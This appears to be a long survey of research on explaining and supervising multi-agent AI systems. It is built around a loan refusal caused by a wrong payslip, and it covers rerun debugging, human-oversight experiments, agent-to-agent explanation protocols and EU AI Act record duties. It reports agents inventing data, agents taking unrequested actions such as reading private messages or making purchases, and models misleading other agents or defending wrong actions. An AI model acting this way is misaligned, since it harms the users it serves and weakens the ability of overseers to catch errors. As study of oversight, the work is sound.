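A developer who has a full trace and can rerun the system might not need an explanation of the failure. AGDebugger, which Epperson and colleagues presented in 2025, lets a developer rewind a team of agents to an earlier message, edit it and rerun the agents from there. In a study with 14 participants, Epperson and colleagues found that these resets were important to how people debugged. This finding doesn't establish how much time the tool saves.

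Chen and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of traces with reruns, though a model did the debugging. With only the agents' outputs, the model identified the faulty step in 17% of failures. Adding the agents' inputs and a description of the system raised this to 30%. Letting the model also rerun the system to test possible faults raised it to 33%, or about seven more failures out of 220. These results are from tests in which the model was given the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, which developers often lack, reruns helped it identify the faulty step in only about three more failures.

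By these figures, a better trace helps far more than the ability to rerun steps. But the experiment probably makes reruns look less useful than they are, for two reasons. The model reran only steps that it already suspected, so a rerun couldn't reveal a cause it had overlooked. Its answers were also scored against the judgments of people who had read the traces, so if a rerun had shown that those people were wrong, the model's correct answer would have been marked as an error.

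Developers can also rerun an agent to check whether a repair works, which matters more to them than agreement with an annotator. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues in which repairs that passed a counterfactual check raised the task completion rate by 22.4% on average.

Part of the case for explanations is that a causal account of a failure helps a model find the fault. Liao and colleagues had a model look for the faulty step in failed runs. For teams assembled by an algorithm, it found the right step in 29% of failures when it picked suspicious steps directly, and in 50% when it also had an account of how errors spread and where agents got stuck in loops. For the team designed by people, the figures were 19% and 33%. The model had the same trace both times, so the improvement came from working out how the steps were connected.

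However, Jin and colleagues' method scores each step without giving a reason, and it performs about as well. If a developer only wants to know where to look, a list of steps ranked by score may be enough.

Written reasons can also be wrong in ways that waste a developer's time. In one of Madvil and colleagues' examples, an agent had to find two airflow figures in a YouTube video, failed, and made them up. The judge of the whole run identified the answer as invented. The judge of the final step gave it a poor score, 2 out of 5, but wrote that the response "correctly represents" the figures. A developer who read only that comment would have moved on to another step.

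None of these benchmark studies measured whether a person found a fault sooner with the model's help. The Whyline's results suggest that good answers to "why?" questions can save a great deal of time, but its answers came from the program's actual execution. A model's account of another model's choice may not reflect what produced that choice, for the same reasons that agents' own accounts are unreliable.

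Explanations may be most useful for deciding which steps to replay from. Replaying a 257-step run ten times from every step would take 2,570 continuations. On one part of Chen and colleagues' benchmark, Jin and colleagues' method ranked the right step in its top five in 78% of failures, but first in only 36%. Replaying ten times from each of those five steps would take 50 continuations, and each wrong suggestion would use up ten of them.

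A ranked list is less useful once the developer has found the step and must repair it. A replay can show that the choice of payslip mattered, but not what to change in the retrieval agent. A suggested reason, such as "it takes the first document in the list", gives the developer something to test by reordering the documents in other applicants' files. If the agent usually picks whichever document comes first, the developer knows what to repair and has a good reason to check the lender's earlier refusals. If it doesn't, they can test the next suggestion, perhaps that the agent misreads dates.

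## Do explanations help people supervise agents?

A developer who doubts an explanation can replay the run, but the lender's employee who must decide whether to send the refusal letter may have only a few minutes and the information the system displays.

Studies of such displays measure three outcomes: whether people like an explanation, whether they trust the system more after reading it, and whether they catch more of its errors. Only the last shows better supervision. An employee can find the account of the refusal clear, trust the agent more because of it, and still send the letter without catching the agent's error.

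Trust and error detection can even move in opposite directions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people chains of thought that contained errors, and found that those who reported more trust and agreement detected fewer of them. This is only a correlation, and people who miss an error have less reason for distrust. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes an experiment that measures error detection and reliance separately, by asking participants to pick the step where they think an error occurred and to rate how far they would rely on the reasoning.

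### Experiments before agents

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), about 100 crowdworkers per condition judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered law school admission test questions. Some saw an AI's recommendation with its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so nobody could do well just by copying it.

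On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time without explanations and 88% with them. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The researchers also showed people evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they were no more accurate overall.

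Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that explanations had failed because checking them took as much effort as doing the task. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

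Highlighting the AI's path on the maze reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve without help, but not in the smaller ones. Listing the same path as moves ("left, up, right") didn't help in mazes of any size. When the path changed colour where it went through a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

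A maze is an unusually favourable case for explanations, because anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall. Comparing the dates on two payslips is nearly as easy. Reading a trace of the whole loan application is harder, more like following the list of moves.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe an earlier study that forced people to think before they relied on the AI, for example by making them wait for its explanation. Participants accepted less of the AI's wrong advice, but also less of its right advice. They performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a lender that chose a display by asking employees which they preferred could easily choose a bad one.

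### Approving plans and actions

Agents give people more to supervise than a single answer. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking flights. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan, some could correct its actions one by one, some could do both, and some could do neither.

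Three of the six plans were flawed. Of the participants who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed one. Editing slightly improved one of the flawed plans but made all three good plans slightly worse on average. Supervising the actions helped most on a task where the plan was sound but the assistant often picked the wrong travel itinerary. The success rate there rose from about 5% to about 22%, so most runs still failed even when a person approved the steps. Participants who both edited the plans and supervised the actions also reported a heavier workload.

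The loan example has the same structure as the itinerary task. The plan "Get proof of income, calculate the score, apply the cutoff" is good, but an employee who approved it could not tell from it that the retrieval agent would pick the wrong payslip.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested approval of individual actions with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

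People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these seven unrequested actions. A second group was asked about only ten actions, because a model had approved the other eight, and allowed 46%. Cutting the interruptions by almost half didn't make people stricter. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, 60% of the unrequested actions in this group went ahead. Participants in all three groups still reported a high degree of control.

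Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. In the first group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might want. The comparison with the third group is also imperfect, because Yan assigned some late recruits only to that group. Every request described the action in plain language, so the results show that a clear description isn't enough to make people refuse, but not whether giving a reason for the action would have helped.

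### Reading and watching a run

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and lists its steps. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. They found the list of steps long and repetitive.

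The researchers then tried shorter displays. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between displays. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this easy to believe because it doesn't show how well the agent carried out each step.

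In the third study, the researchers linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant steps and compared this display with the ordinary step list. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one. But the published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole difference came from two correct answers that people rejected with the old display.

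People did catch errors faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average compared with 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident in their answer, rating their confidence at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 without the new display. The researchers suspect that green check marks beside the requirements contributed to this. The display marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, even if the trace was wrong. In the loan case, a check mark beside "proof of income obtained" would be accurate but could still reassure the employee about the wrong payslip.

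Watching an agent can also narrow people's attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did eight tasks alone on websites with manipulative designs, and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. They could pause a recording or stop the task. People avoided the manipulation more often when supervising in 10 of the 16 tasks, and in four more everyone avoided it both when supervising and when alone. When a box was ticked in advance, for example, 80% avoided the manipulation when supervising, compared with 33% when alone.

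Much of this improvement came from people stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the item the agent had selected. "I did not even see other ones," one participant said. Similarly, an employee who follows the retrieval agent to payslip A might never learn that payslip B exists.

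### Checking that misses the error

Supervisors who miss errors have often done some checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests didn't catch. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions.

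Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did more than the required test in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those the extra checks were generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases, participants produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't recognise it.

One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't expose the error, but testing a charge with an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero and wasn't. An explanation would have to direct people to refunds to help them find this error.

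After participants saw which of their solutions to the first three tasks had failed, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may account for part of the gain. They checked about as often as before but targeted their checks better. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

An obvious failure also seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

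### Too many steps, and agents that seem to agree

Jang and Sundar (2026) argue in *Less Interaction But More Explanation* that step-by-step displays can undermine the supervision they are meant to support. They write that ChatGPT's agent mode shows more steps than users can review, which may make users less willing to supervise at all.

They also warn that people may mistake coordination for validation. If several agents worked on a result, a user may assume they checked one another. If the display calls one of them a specialist, the user may trust its step for that reason alone. In the loan case, three components used the 1,900 euro figure, but only the retrieval agent had seen the payslips.

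Jang and Sundar therefore want systems to explain how agents' outputs were combined, as well as what each agent did and where it was uncertain. For the loan, one sentence would be enough: "The scoring tool and the decision agent used the retrieval agent's figure without checking it."

Jang and Sundar's paper reports no experiment. Their complaint about too many steps fits what Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed, but neither team varied the number of steps to measure the effect. Their warning about coordination draws on older psychological research into how people judge credibility, and none of the experiments described here tested it on teams of agents. They also suggest letting users choose which explanations they see and when. They cite evidence that people feel more in control when they can customise a chatbot's answers, but Yan's participants felt in control while approving actions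 nobody had requested.

### Judging an explanation by what the reader does with it

Some researchers propose judging explanations by their actionability, or whether they help the reader act. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imagined decisions made with an AI system. They used the interviews to list 12 kinds of information and 60 actions that people would take with that information. The actions include making requests to the system, taking steps outside it (such as phoning a pharmacist) and changing their minds. A designer would write down which action each piece of information should lead to, then test whether users take it.

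The catalogue records what people said they would do, and a listed action isn't necessarily a good one. One doctor, for example, trusted a model more after learning which variables it had used. For supervision, an explanation has to be judged by whether the reader does something better because of it. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that actionability can't replace faithfulness, since nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

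The table applies this test to four displays that the lender's employee might see.

| Display | What the employee can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| "Score 540, cutoff 600" | Confirm that 540 is below 600, and let the refusal stand |
| The full trace | Search it for anything odd, if there is time |
| "Payslip A is the most recent" | Accept a false statement, or open the file to check it |
| "Income of 1,900 from payslip A. Payslip B shows 3,200 and was not used." | Compare the dates, run the score again with 3,200, get 630 and reverse the refusal |

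The last display is the most useful, although it doesn't show why the agent chose payslip A. The employee can check it in under a minute, much as they could check a highlighted path through a maze.

A fair test must also include refusals that were right. Suppose 10 of 100 refusals are wrong, and an employee with the plain score corrects 2 of them, leaving 8 wrong decisions. With a new display, the employee corrects 8 but also overturns 5 refusals that were right, leaving 7 wrong decisions. Counting only the corrected errors would make the new display look far better than it is.

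### How much to show, and when

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they supervise agents by setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works and reviewing the result.

In the loan example, the error isn't yet visible when the employee approves the plan, and a review after the letter has gone out is too late to spare the applicant. Approving every document search would take a lot of attention, and Yan's results suggest that many approvals would be careless. A sensible compromise is to interrupt the employee once, just before the letter goes out, and show the two conflicting figures at the top, with the full trace a click away.

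The lender could save employees more attention by interrupting them only when documents conflict. But a file that contained only an outdated payslip would then trigger no warning, and the employee might take that to mean someone had checked it. Warning about every file would avoid this problem, but employees might soon learn to click through the warnings.

The experiments can't show where to strike this balance, because errors were far more common in them than in most workplaces. Half the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study were wrong, as were two-thirds of the agent's first attempts in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. An employee who sees one wrong refusal in 200 may well be less alert than these participants. The sessions were also short, and no participant was supervising an agent in their own job.

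The lender could get better evidence by adding old cases with known errors to an employee's queue, making sure no letters go out for them. It could then compare displays by how many wrong refusals the employee corrects, how many sound ones the employee overturns, and how long each case takes.

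## What changes when agents explain themselves to other agents?

The lender's employee has little time for each refusal, but an agent acting for the applicant could read the whole trace in seconds and ask twenty follow-up questions. Limited attention is therefore much less of a problem. The harder problems are that the two agents work for different parties, may run on different models, and may define a word like "income" differently.

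Suppose the applicant's agent asks why the lender refused the loan, and the lender's decision agent replies, "Income of 1,900 euros from payslip A gave a score of 540, and the cutoff is 600." This reply lets the applicant's agent do several things that a bare "refused" would not. It can compare the 1,900 with the applicant's own records to decide whether to rely on the refusal. If the records show 3,200, it can dispute that figure instead of the whole decision. If it had assumed that the lender's agent always uses the latest document, it can correct that assumption and send only the current payslip next time. It can also tell the applicant that the lender used an old payslip.

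Most research on explanation doesn't cover explanations between agents. *Engineering Inter-agent Explainability* (Beaumont, Yan and colleagues, 2025) surveys work on BDI agents, which have explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and finds that researchers mostly had human readers in mind. A few protocols for explanation between agents exist, and they settle matters that two language models exchanging messages in English would leave open.

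### Messages that declare their purpose

In an agent communication language, the sender marks each message as a kind of act, such as telling, asking or requesting. The idea comes from the philosopher John Searle's theory of speech acts, which treats saying something as a kind of action. *AgentSpeaX*, by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, describes how this works in KQML, an early language of this kind. A message contains an identifier, the name of the other agent, a type and content. A "tell" message updates the receiver's beliefs, and an "achieve" message requests that the receiver make something true. An agent that sends an "ask" message suspends its current task until the reply arrives.

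Winikoff and colleagues add two message types, AskWhy and TellWhy. Their agents are BDI programs that keep a time-stamped trace of their beliefs, plans and actions. When an AskWhy message about an action arrives, software searches the trace for the goal the action served, the beliefs it depended on, and any preference for one plan over another. A cleaning robot might answer that it picked up some garbage because it believed garbage was there, wanted to take it to the bin, and preferred this to exploring further. If the question names an alternative, the software leaves out every factor that would have supported the alternative equally well. If the trace contains no such action at that time, the agent answers that it didn't do it.

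Like MYCIN's printed rules, these answers are faithful because they come from steps that the program executed. The lender's retrieval agent could also send a TellWhy message, but its language model would have to write the content, so the message would still be a self-explanation. The meaning of "tell" would also have to change. Agents in one system can reasonably believe what they tell each other, but an applicant's agent that believed the lender's figure of 1,900 euros would have no reason to dispute it.

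### Rules for a conversation

Formal dialogue games add rules to a list of message types, which doesn't by itself determine which message may follow which. The rules cover how a conversation starts, which moves the parties may make and in what order, what commits them to a statement, and how the conversation ends.

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, derived such rules by labelling the parts of 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, chatbot logs, Reddit question sessions and Supreme Court transcripts. In the resulting protocol, the explainer answers a question with an explanation or a clarifying question. The explainee can then accept the explanation, ask for more, or start an argument within the explanation. The applicant's agent would start an argument by replying that the income was 3,200.

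To test the protocol, the researchers had 14 people play the board game Ticket to Ride on a computer, with help from an agent that predicted the opponent's moves. A hidden researcher worded the agent's messages. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 followed the protocol. This is limited evidence for the protocol, because the hidden researcher was also following it and ended any dialogue in which a participant broke it.

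Madumal and colleagues left out rules about commitment because they couldn't observe commitments in the transcripts. This is a serious gap for agents from different firms. The lender's agent might blame the applicant's income in one message and her debts in the next, and no rule would hold it to the first answer.

Other designs focus on finding the exact point of disagreement. In *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, two parties reveal their traces of the same events a little at a time, until they find a difference or conclude that the traces agree. Dennis and Oren expected one party to be human, but two agents could do the same. The applicant's agent might accept that 540 is below the cutoff and that an income of 1,900 gives 540, but dispute the income. The lender wouldn't have to reveal anything else.

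*Providing personalized Explanations* (Luo, Studer and Dastani, 2023) shows how an explainer can correct its beliefs about the other agent. It treats an explanation as a tree of premises and deductions that leads to a claim. The explainee understands the explanation only if it can justify every premise and deduction. The explainee reports which parts it couldn't justify, and the explainer uses this feedback to choose the next explanation. If the applicant's agent accepts the arithmetic but not the income figure, the lender's agent learns to give the source of that figure rather than a longer account of the scoring.

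Luo and colleagues prove that the conversation ends with the explainee able to justify the claim, as long as the explainer knows at least one explanation the explainee can understand. But in their logic, anything an agent can fully justify is true, so the proof doesn't cover a lender's agent that passes on the wrong income, believing it to be right.

### Asking why, why not, or nothing

*A General-Purpose Protocol for Multi-Agent based Explanations* (Ciatto, Magnini and colleagues, 2023) presents a protocol for agents that make recommendations, implemented in a Python library called PyXMas. The protocol has two roles, explainee and explainer, and 13 types of message. The explainee sends a query, receives a recommendation, and can accept it without asking for an explanation. An earlier protocol for recommending recipes attached an explanation every time, and Ciatto and colleagues worried that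 unrequested explanations would burden people. An agent can read them easily, but it has no use for a long account of why the lender approved a loan.

An explainee that wants a reason can send a Why message. If it finds the answer unclear, it can keep asking for a better one. It can instead send a WhyNot message that names another outcome. The explainer then either compares the two outcomes or explains why the alternative is invalid. Nearly every message repeats the query and the recommendation it concerns, so the receiver can act on it without looking up the rest of the conversation.

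The applicant's agent would naturally begin with WhyNot and name approval as the alternative. The lender's agent would reply that approval is invalid because 540 is below 600. The protocol then fits the loan badly, because the applicant's agent can only accept the refusal or override it. An override makes sense in the researchers' example of someone who wants a steakhouse despite a diet, since that person decides where to eat, but a lender wouldn't let an applicant override a refusal.

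Starting with "Why" works better. The applicant's agent can keep replying that the explanation is unclear until the lender's agent mentions payslip A, although the message has no field for saying which part is unclear. The applicant's agent can then report a "collision" between the refusal and her income of 3,200, and the lender's agent has to make a new recommendation. However, the protocol has no step for checking her income. Ciatto and colleagues were mainly thinking of users who describe their own tastes, such as being vegetarian, which don't need proof.

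### Arguing over a shared graph

Rago, Li and Toni (2023), in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, give each agent a private graph in which arguments attack or support one another. Every argument has a starting score between 0 and 1, which reflects how convincing the agent finds it on its own. The agent then adjusts the score for the argument's attackers and supporters. In one of the methods they use, the adjusted score s is

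s = v − v × (A − S) if A ≥ S

s = v + (1 − v) × (S − A) if S > A

where v is the starting score, A the combined strength of the attackers and S that of the supporters. Two attackers with strengths p and q have a combined strength of p + q − pq, and supporters combine in the same way. The agent's stance on a claim is positive if the claim scores above 0.5, and negative if it scores below.

The agents take turns adding attacks and supports to a shared graph. Each agent copies the others' additions into its private graph but chooses its own starting score for any new argument. The agents don't share their scores, only their stance on the main claim. The exchange ends when they have the same stance or give up.

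Suppose the claim is "the refusal should stand", with a starting score of 0.5, and there are three arguments:

- P, "the payslip used shows 1,900 euros", supports the claim.
- Q, "another payslip shows 3,200 euros", attacks the claim.
- R, "the payslip for 1,900 is out of date", attacks P.

The lender's agent knows only P and gives it 0.8. The applicant's agent knows all three and gives them 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. In its private graph, R reduces P to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08, so the claim scores 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.08) = 0.14. The lender's agent accepts the claim and the applicant's agent rejects it. This is how the lender's agent changes its stance:

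| Added to the shared graph | Lender's score for the new argument | Lender's score for the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P, by the lender's agent | already known | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90 |
| Q, by the applicant's agent | 0.7 | 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.55 |
| R, by the applicant's agent | 0.5, which reduces P to 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.35 |

After Q, the refusal still stands, but only narrowly. After R, both agents reject the claim, and the shared graph shows why. The lender could show that graph to its employee, and the applicant's agent could turn it into a sentence for the applicant.

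The outcome depends heavily on how much the lender's agent trusts the other side. If it had given R a score of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the claim would have stayed at 0.51 and the refusal would have stood.

The applicant's agent also has to choose which argument to use first. R is its strongest, at 0.9, but by the agent's own scores Q would have a larger effect. Adding Q to a graph that contains only P would lower the claim from 0.90 to 0.50, while adding R would lower it to 0.54. Rago and colleagues compared these two ways of choosing in simulated disputes between a "machine" and a "human", both of them programs with 15 randomly scored arguments. They ran 1,000 disputes for each setting. The disputes ended in agreement 42.2% of the time when the machine always picked its strongest argument, and 48.4% of the time when it picked the argument with the largest expected effect.

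Letting both sides argue made a larger difference. When the machine presented up to four arguments at once and the human never replied, only 8.6% of disputes ended in agreement. When both sides argued, 18.8% ended in agreement even if the machine gave the human's arguments no weight, and 55.5% did if it gave every new argument the maximum starting score. But with the maximum starting score, the machine's original view prevailed in only 20.4% of settled disputes, compared with 79.3% when it gave the human's arguments no weight. These simulated disputes had no right answers, so the figures measure agreement, not accuracy.

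Rago and colleagues also assume that the agents agree on whether one argument attacks or supports another. *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) drops this assumption. In its example, one agent mentions pineapple on the pizza as a reason to avoid a restaurant, and the other, which likes pineapple, takes it as a reason to go. Something similar could happen with the loan if a lender's fraud-checking agent took the second payslip as a sign of forgery, and therefore as support for the refusal.

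### Did the other agent understand?

*A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) looks for evidence of understanding in agents' replies to each other. Each agent can make a prediction, explain it, learn from another agent's message, and check whether two predictions match and two explanations agree. An agent ratifies a message if it agrees with both the prediction and the explanation. If it disagrees but can change its own model to agree, it revises. Otherwise, it rejects the message if it can't make sense of it and refutes it if it can.

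In the loan case, the lender's agent would open with "refuse, because the income is 1,900". The applicant's agent would refute this with "approve, because the income is 3,200". The lender's agent would then open payslip B and revise its decision, and the applicant's agent would ratify the revised decision. Baskar and colleagues count an exchange as intelligible to an agent if that agent ratifies or revises at least once and never rejects. By that definition, this exchange is intelligible to both agents.

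It would also count as intelligible to both if payslip B were a forgery, because the definition depends only on the type of reply. An agent that understood a reason, refuted it and ended the session would fail the test. Baskar and colleagues accept this, since the reply alone doesn't show whether the agent understood the reason and disagreed or couldn't follow it.

They also apply the model to earlier studies. In one, a senior radiologist judged a program's Covid diagnoses for 30 X-rays and its explanations for them. The diagnosis was correct in all 17 cases where the radiologist found the explanation sufficient, but in only 4 of the other 13. A receiver that can judge explanations could therefore use them to decide which results to rely on, although the link may look stronger than it is because the same person judged both the diagnoses and the explanations.

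Explanations can also improve the receiver's predictions. In research on drug design, researchers gave neural networks logical statements about molecules, based on chemists' knowledge. With these statements, one type of network made better predictions on 71 of 73 datasets, and another type on 63. This shows that machines can benefit from good reasons, though it doesn't show whether they can recognise bad ones.

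The model works only if both agents use compatible tests for whether two explanations agree. Agents that reason in formal logic can compare formulas. For explanations in ordinary language, Baskar and colleagues expect that developers may have to train a model to compare them, and that model could make mistakes too.

### Should agents explain themselves to other agents first?

*Not just for humans* (Omicini, 2020) argues that explanation should be a basic tool of communication between agents, not just an addition that makes systems understandable to people. In one example, a legal system contains some agents that learned from databases of cases and others that reason with formal rules. These agents can exchange messages in a common language, but they reach their conclusions in very different ways. Omicini proposes that agents use symbolic techniques to give reasons that other agents can process.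 APICe's *Agents Explaining to Agents*, a summary on a University of Bologna website, goes further and recommends that agents explain themselves "first of all to other agents".

The refused loan supports this view, because the error passed from one agent to another before any person saw it. If the retrieval agent had mentioned payslip B in its reply, the decision agent could have caught the mistake.

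Omicini defines explanation as something the explainer does, whether or not the other party understands. On this view, people who want to share an intuition turn it into a rational account, which they may partly make up. That is a fair description of people, but the main complaint about language models' accounts of their own decisions is also that they may be partly made up. Requiring agents to give one another reasons doesn't ensure that those reasons reflect how they actually made their decisions.

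Different agents also need common terms for their reasons. *Towards an Ontology for Uniform Representations of Agent State* (Beaumont, Yan and Collier, 2025) proposes providing them through ontologies, which are shared vocabularies that software can process. It distinguishes three levels. The lowest describes the details of a particular programming language, the middle one has concepts such as beliefs, goals and plans, and the highest has only four broad categories: constraints, wishes, hows and whats.

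In one example, a self-driving car brakes for a pedestrian whom the car behind hasn't detected. The second car asks why and states what type of agent it is. Both cars run belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs, but in different languages, so the first car answers at the middle level. It intends to slow down because that is its goal, and it has that goal because it believes there is a pedestrian at the crosswalk. The second car can then check whether its own plans call for braking too.

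Beaumont and colleagues expect that a BDI agent and a language-model agent might have to use the highest level. The lender's agent could list the 600 cutoff as a "constraint" and the income of 1,900 as a "what". But both agents would need another vocabulary to define income, since one might mean pay before tax and the other pay after tax. A language model has no list of beliefs to copy from, so it would have to write the entries itself. The result would be easier for another agent to process than free text, but no more reliable.

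The proposal is a preliminary analysis, and the researchers haven't yet built the core ontology. They warn that meaning could get lost when agents translate between levels, and they haven't decided how to evaluate the vocabularies.

### When a convincing reason is wrong

Most of these designs barely address dishonesty. Rago and colleagues consider only truthful agents and leave malicious ones to future work. Even truthful agents can spread an error, for example if the retrieval agent sincerely but mistakenly reports that payslip A is the most recent.

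Mayne and colleagues found that a language model's explanation can mislead other models, and Raval and colleagues found that a model can defend another agent's wrong action in its explanation. Neither study had the models discuss a question and agree on an answer, so neither shows whether exchanging reasons makes a group of agents more accurate.

An error can gain strength through repetition. Suppose three agents each tell the lender's decision agent that payslip A is current, and the decision agent gives each statement a strength of 0.5. Under Rago and colleagues' formula, two such supporters have a combined strength of 0.75 and three have 0.875. If all three agents got the claim from the retrieval agent, the real support is only 0.5. The protocol prevents exact repetition by letting each attack or support enter the shared graph only once, but three differently worded versions could count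 as three arguments.

Baskar and colleagues' agents store each prediction and explanation with its origin. A receiving agent that did the same could discover that three supporting agents had all relied on the same source. This would work only if the record went back to the original source, because otherwise the lender's agent would see three different senders.

A separate checking agent would approve the retrieval agent's reason if it examined only the logic. Like the lender's employee, it would have to open both payslips to find the mistake, though it would at least know from the reason to check the dates.

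### Why not share the raw state?

One might object that agents don't need narrative explanations because they can exchange data directly. The lender's agent could send its entire state, including its instructions, documents and model activations, and the applicant's agent could work out the reasons for the decision from that.

Within one company, there are good reasons for agents to share the evidence behind a choice instead of only explaining it. The retrieval agent could have sent the decision agent both payslips, which would have been more useful than any reason for choosing one. If both agents ran on the same model, the decision agent could even rerun the choice with the payslips in a different order to test whether the order affected it, instead of relying on the retrieval agent's explanation.

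Size is a problem only for some kinds of state. The loan's six-entry log and both payslips would fit in a short message. The log of a run with several hundred steps would be much longer, and the activations from that run would be larger still. The receiver would have to search all this for the part that matters, as the lender's developer does when tracing a fault.

Incompatible internals are a greater obstacle. A model can't use the activations of a differently trained model without some kind of translation. Even the two cars in Beaumont and colleagues' example, which both run BDI programs, record different events. Agents can share text and documents more easily, but as with the retrieval agent's log, these may not reveal why the agent preferred one payslip.

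Confidentiality probably prevents agents from different firms from sharing their full instructions and state. The lender's instructions to its agent might contain its whole credit policy, and the agent's state might include other customers' data. Exchanging arguments lets each side disclose much less. In the worked example, the lender's agent revealed one argument and its stance, but not how strongly it believed anything.

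Sending raw state doesn't remove the incentive to mislead either. A lender that wanted to hide its mistake could omit payslip B from the state it sent, just as it could from an explanation. A complete and signed record would make this harder, but a short reason that names a document is easier to check. Once the applicant's agent knows the figure came from payslip A, it can compare that payslip with the applicant's own copy.

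If the two agents still disagree about the income, they need a source that neither controls. Baskar and colleagues model this source as an "oracle" whose answers are always correct. They prove that, under certain conditions, if one agent has the oracle's answer and the agents reach a consensus, both will agree with the oracle. The applicant's employer could play this role for her income, though employers can make mistakes. Baskar and colleagues point out that exchanging explanations is worthwhile only if consulting the oracle takes far more resources. Asking an employer about every figure in every application would be expensive, but the agents could first use their reasons to narrow the dispute to one payslip and then ask about that.

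## What records and explanations do regulators require?

The applicant's employer can confirm her income, but to find out how the lender came to use the wrong figure, a regulator needs the lender's records and perhaps those of the firms that supplied its agents. The EU's 2024 AI Act has detailed rules on such records. Most of these rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud.

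The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, justifies the law partly by noting that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision. But most of the Act's duties towards regulators and users concern records or general information about a system, not the reasons for a particular decision. An applicant's right to reasons comes from Article 86 of the Act and from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

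The Act divides these duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A lender that assembles its own loan system from two agents and a scoring tool is both. A lender that buys a finished loan system is normally only a deployer, but one that uses a general-purpose agent to judge creditworthiness becomes the provider.

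### What each article requires

The table follows the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Record or explanation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Provider | A system that can log events automatically throughout its lifetime | Record |
| 13 | Provider | Output that deployers can interpret, and instructions for use | Explanation, but of the system in general |
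| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | Neither by name, though supervisors must be able to interpret the output |
| 19 | Provider | Keeping the logs it controls for at least six months | Record |
| 25(4) | Provider and its suppliers | A written agreement on information, access and assistance | Neither, but it can secure both |
| 26 | Deployer | Competent supervisors, monitoring, and at least six months of the logs it controls | Record |
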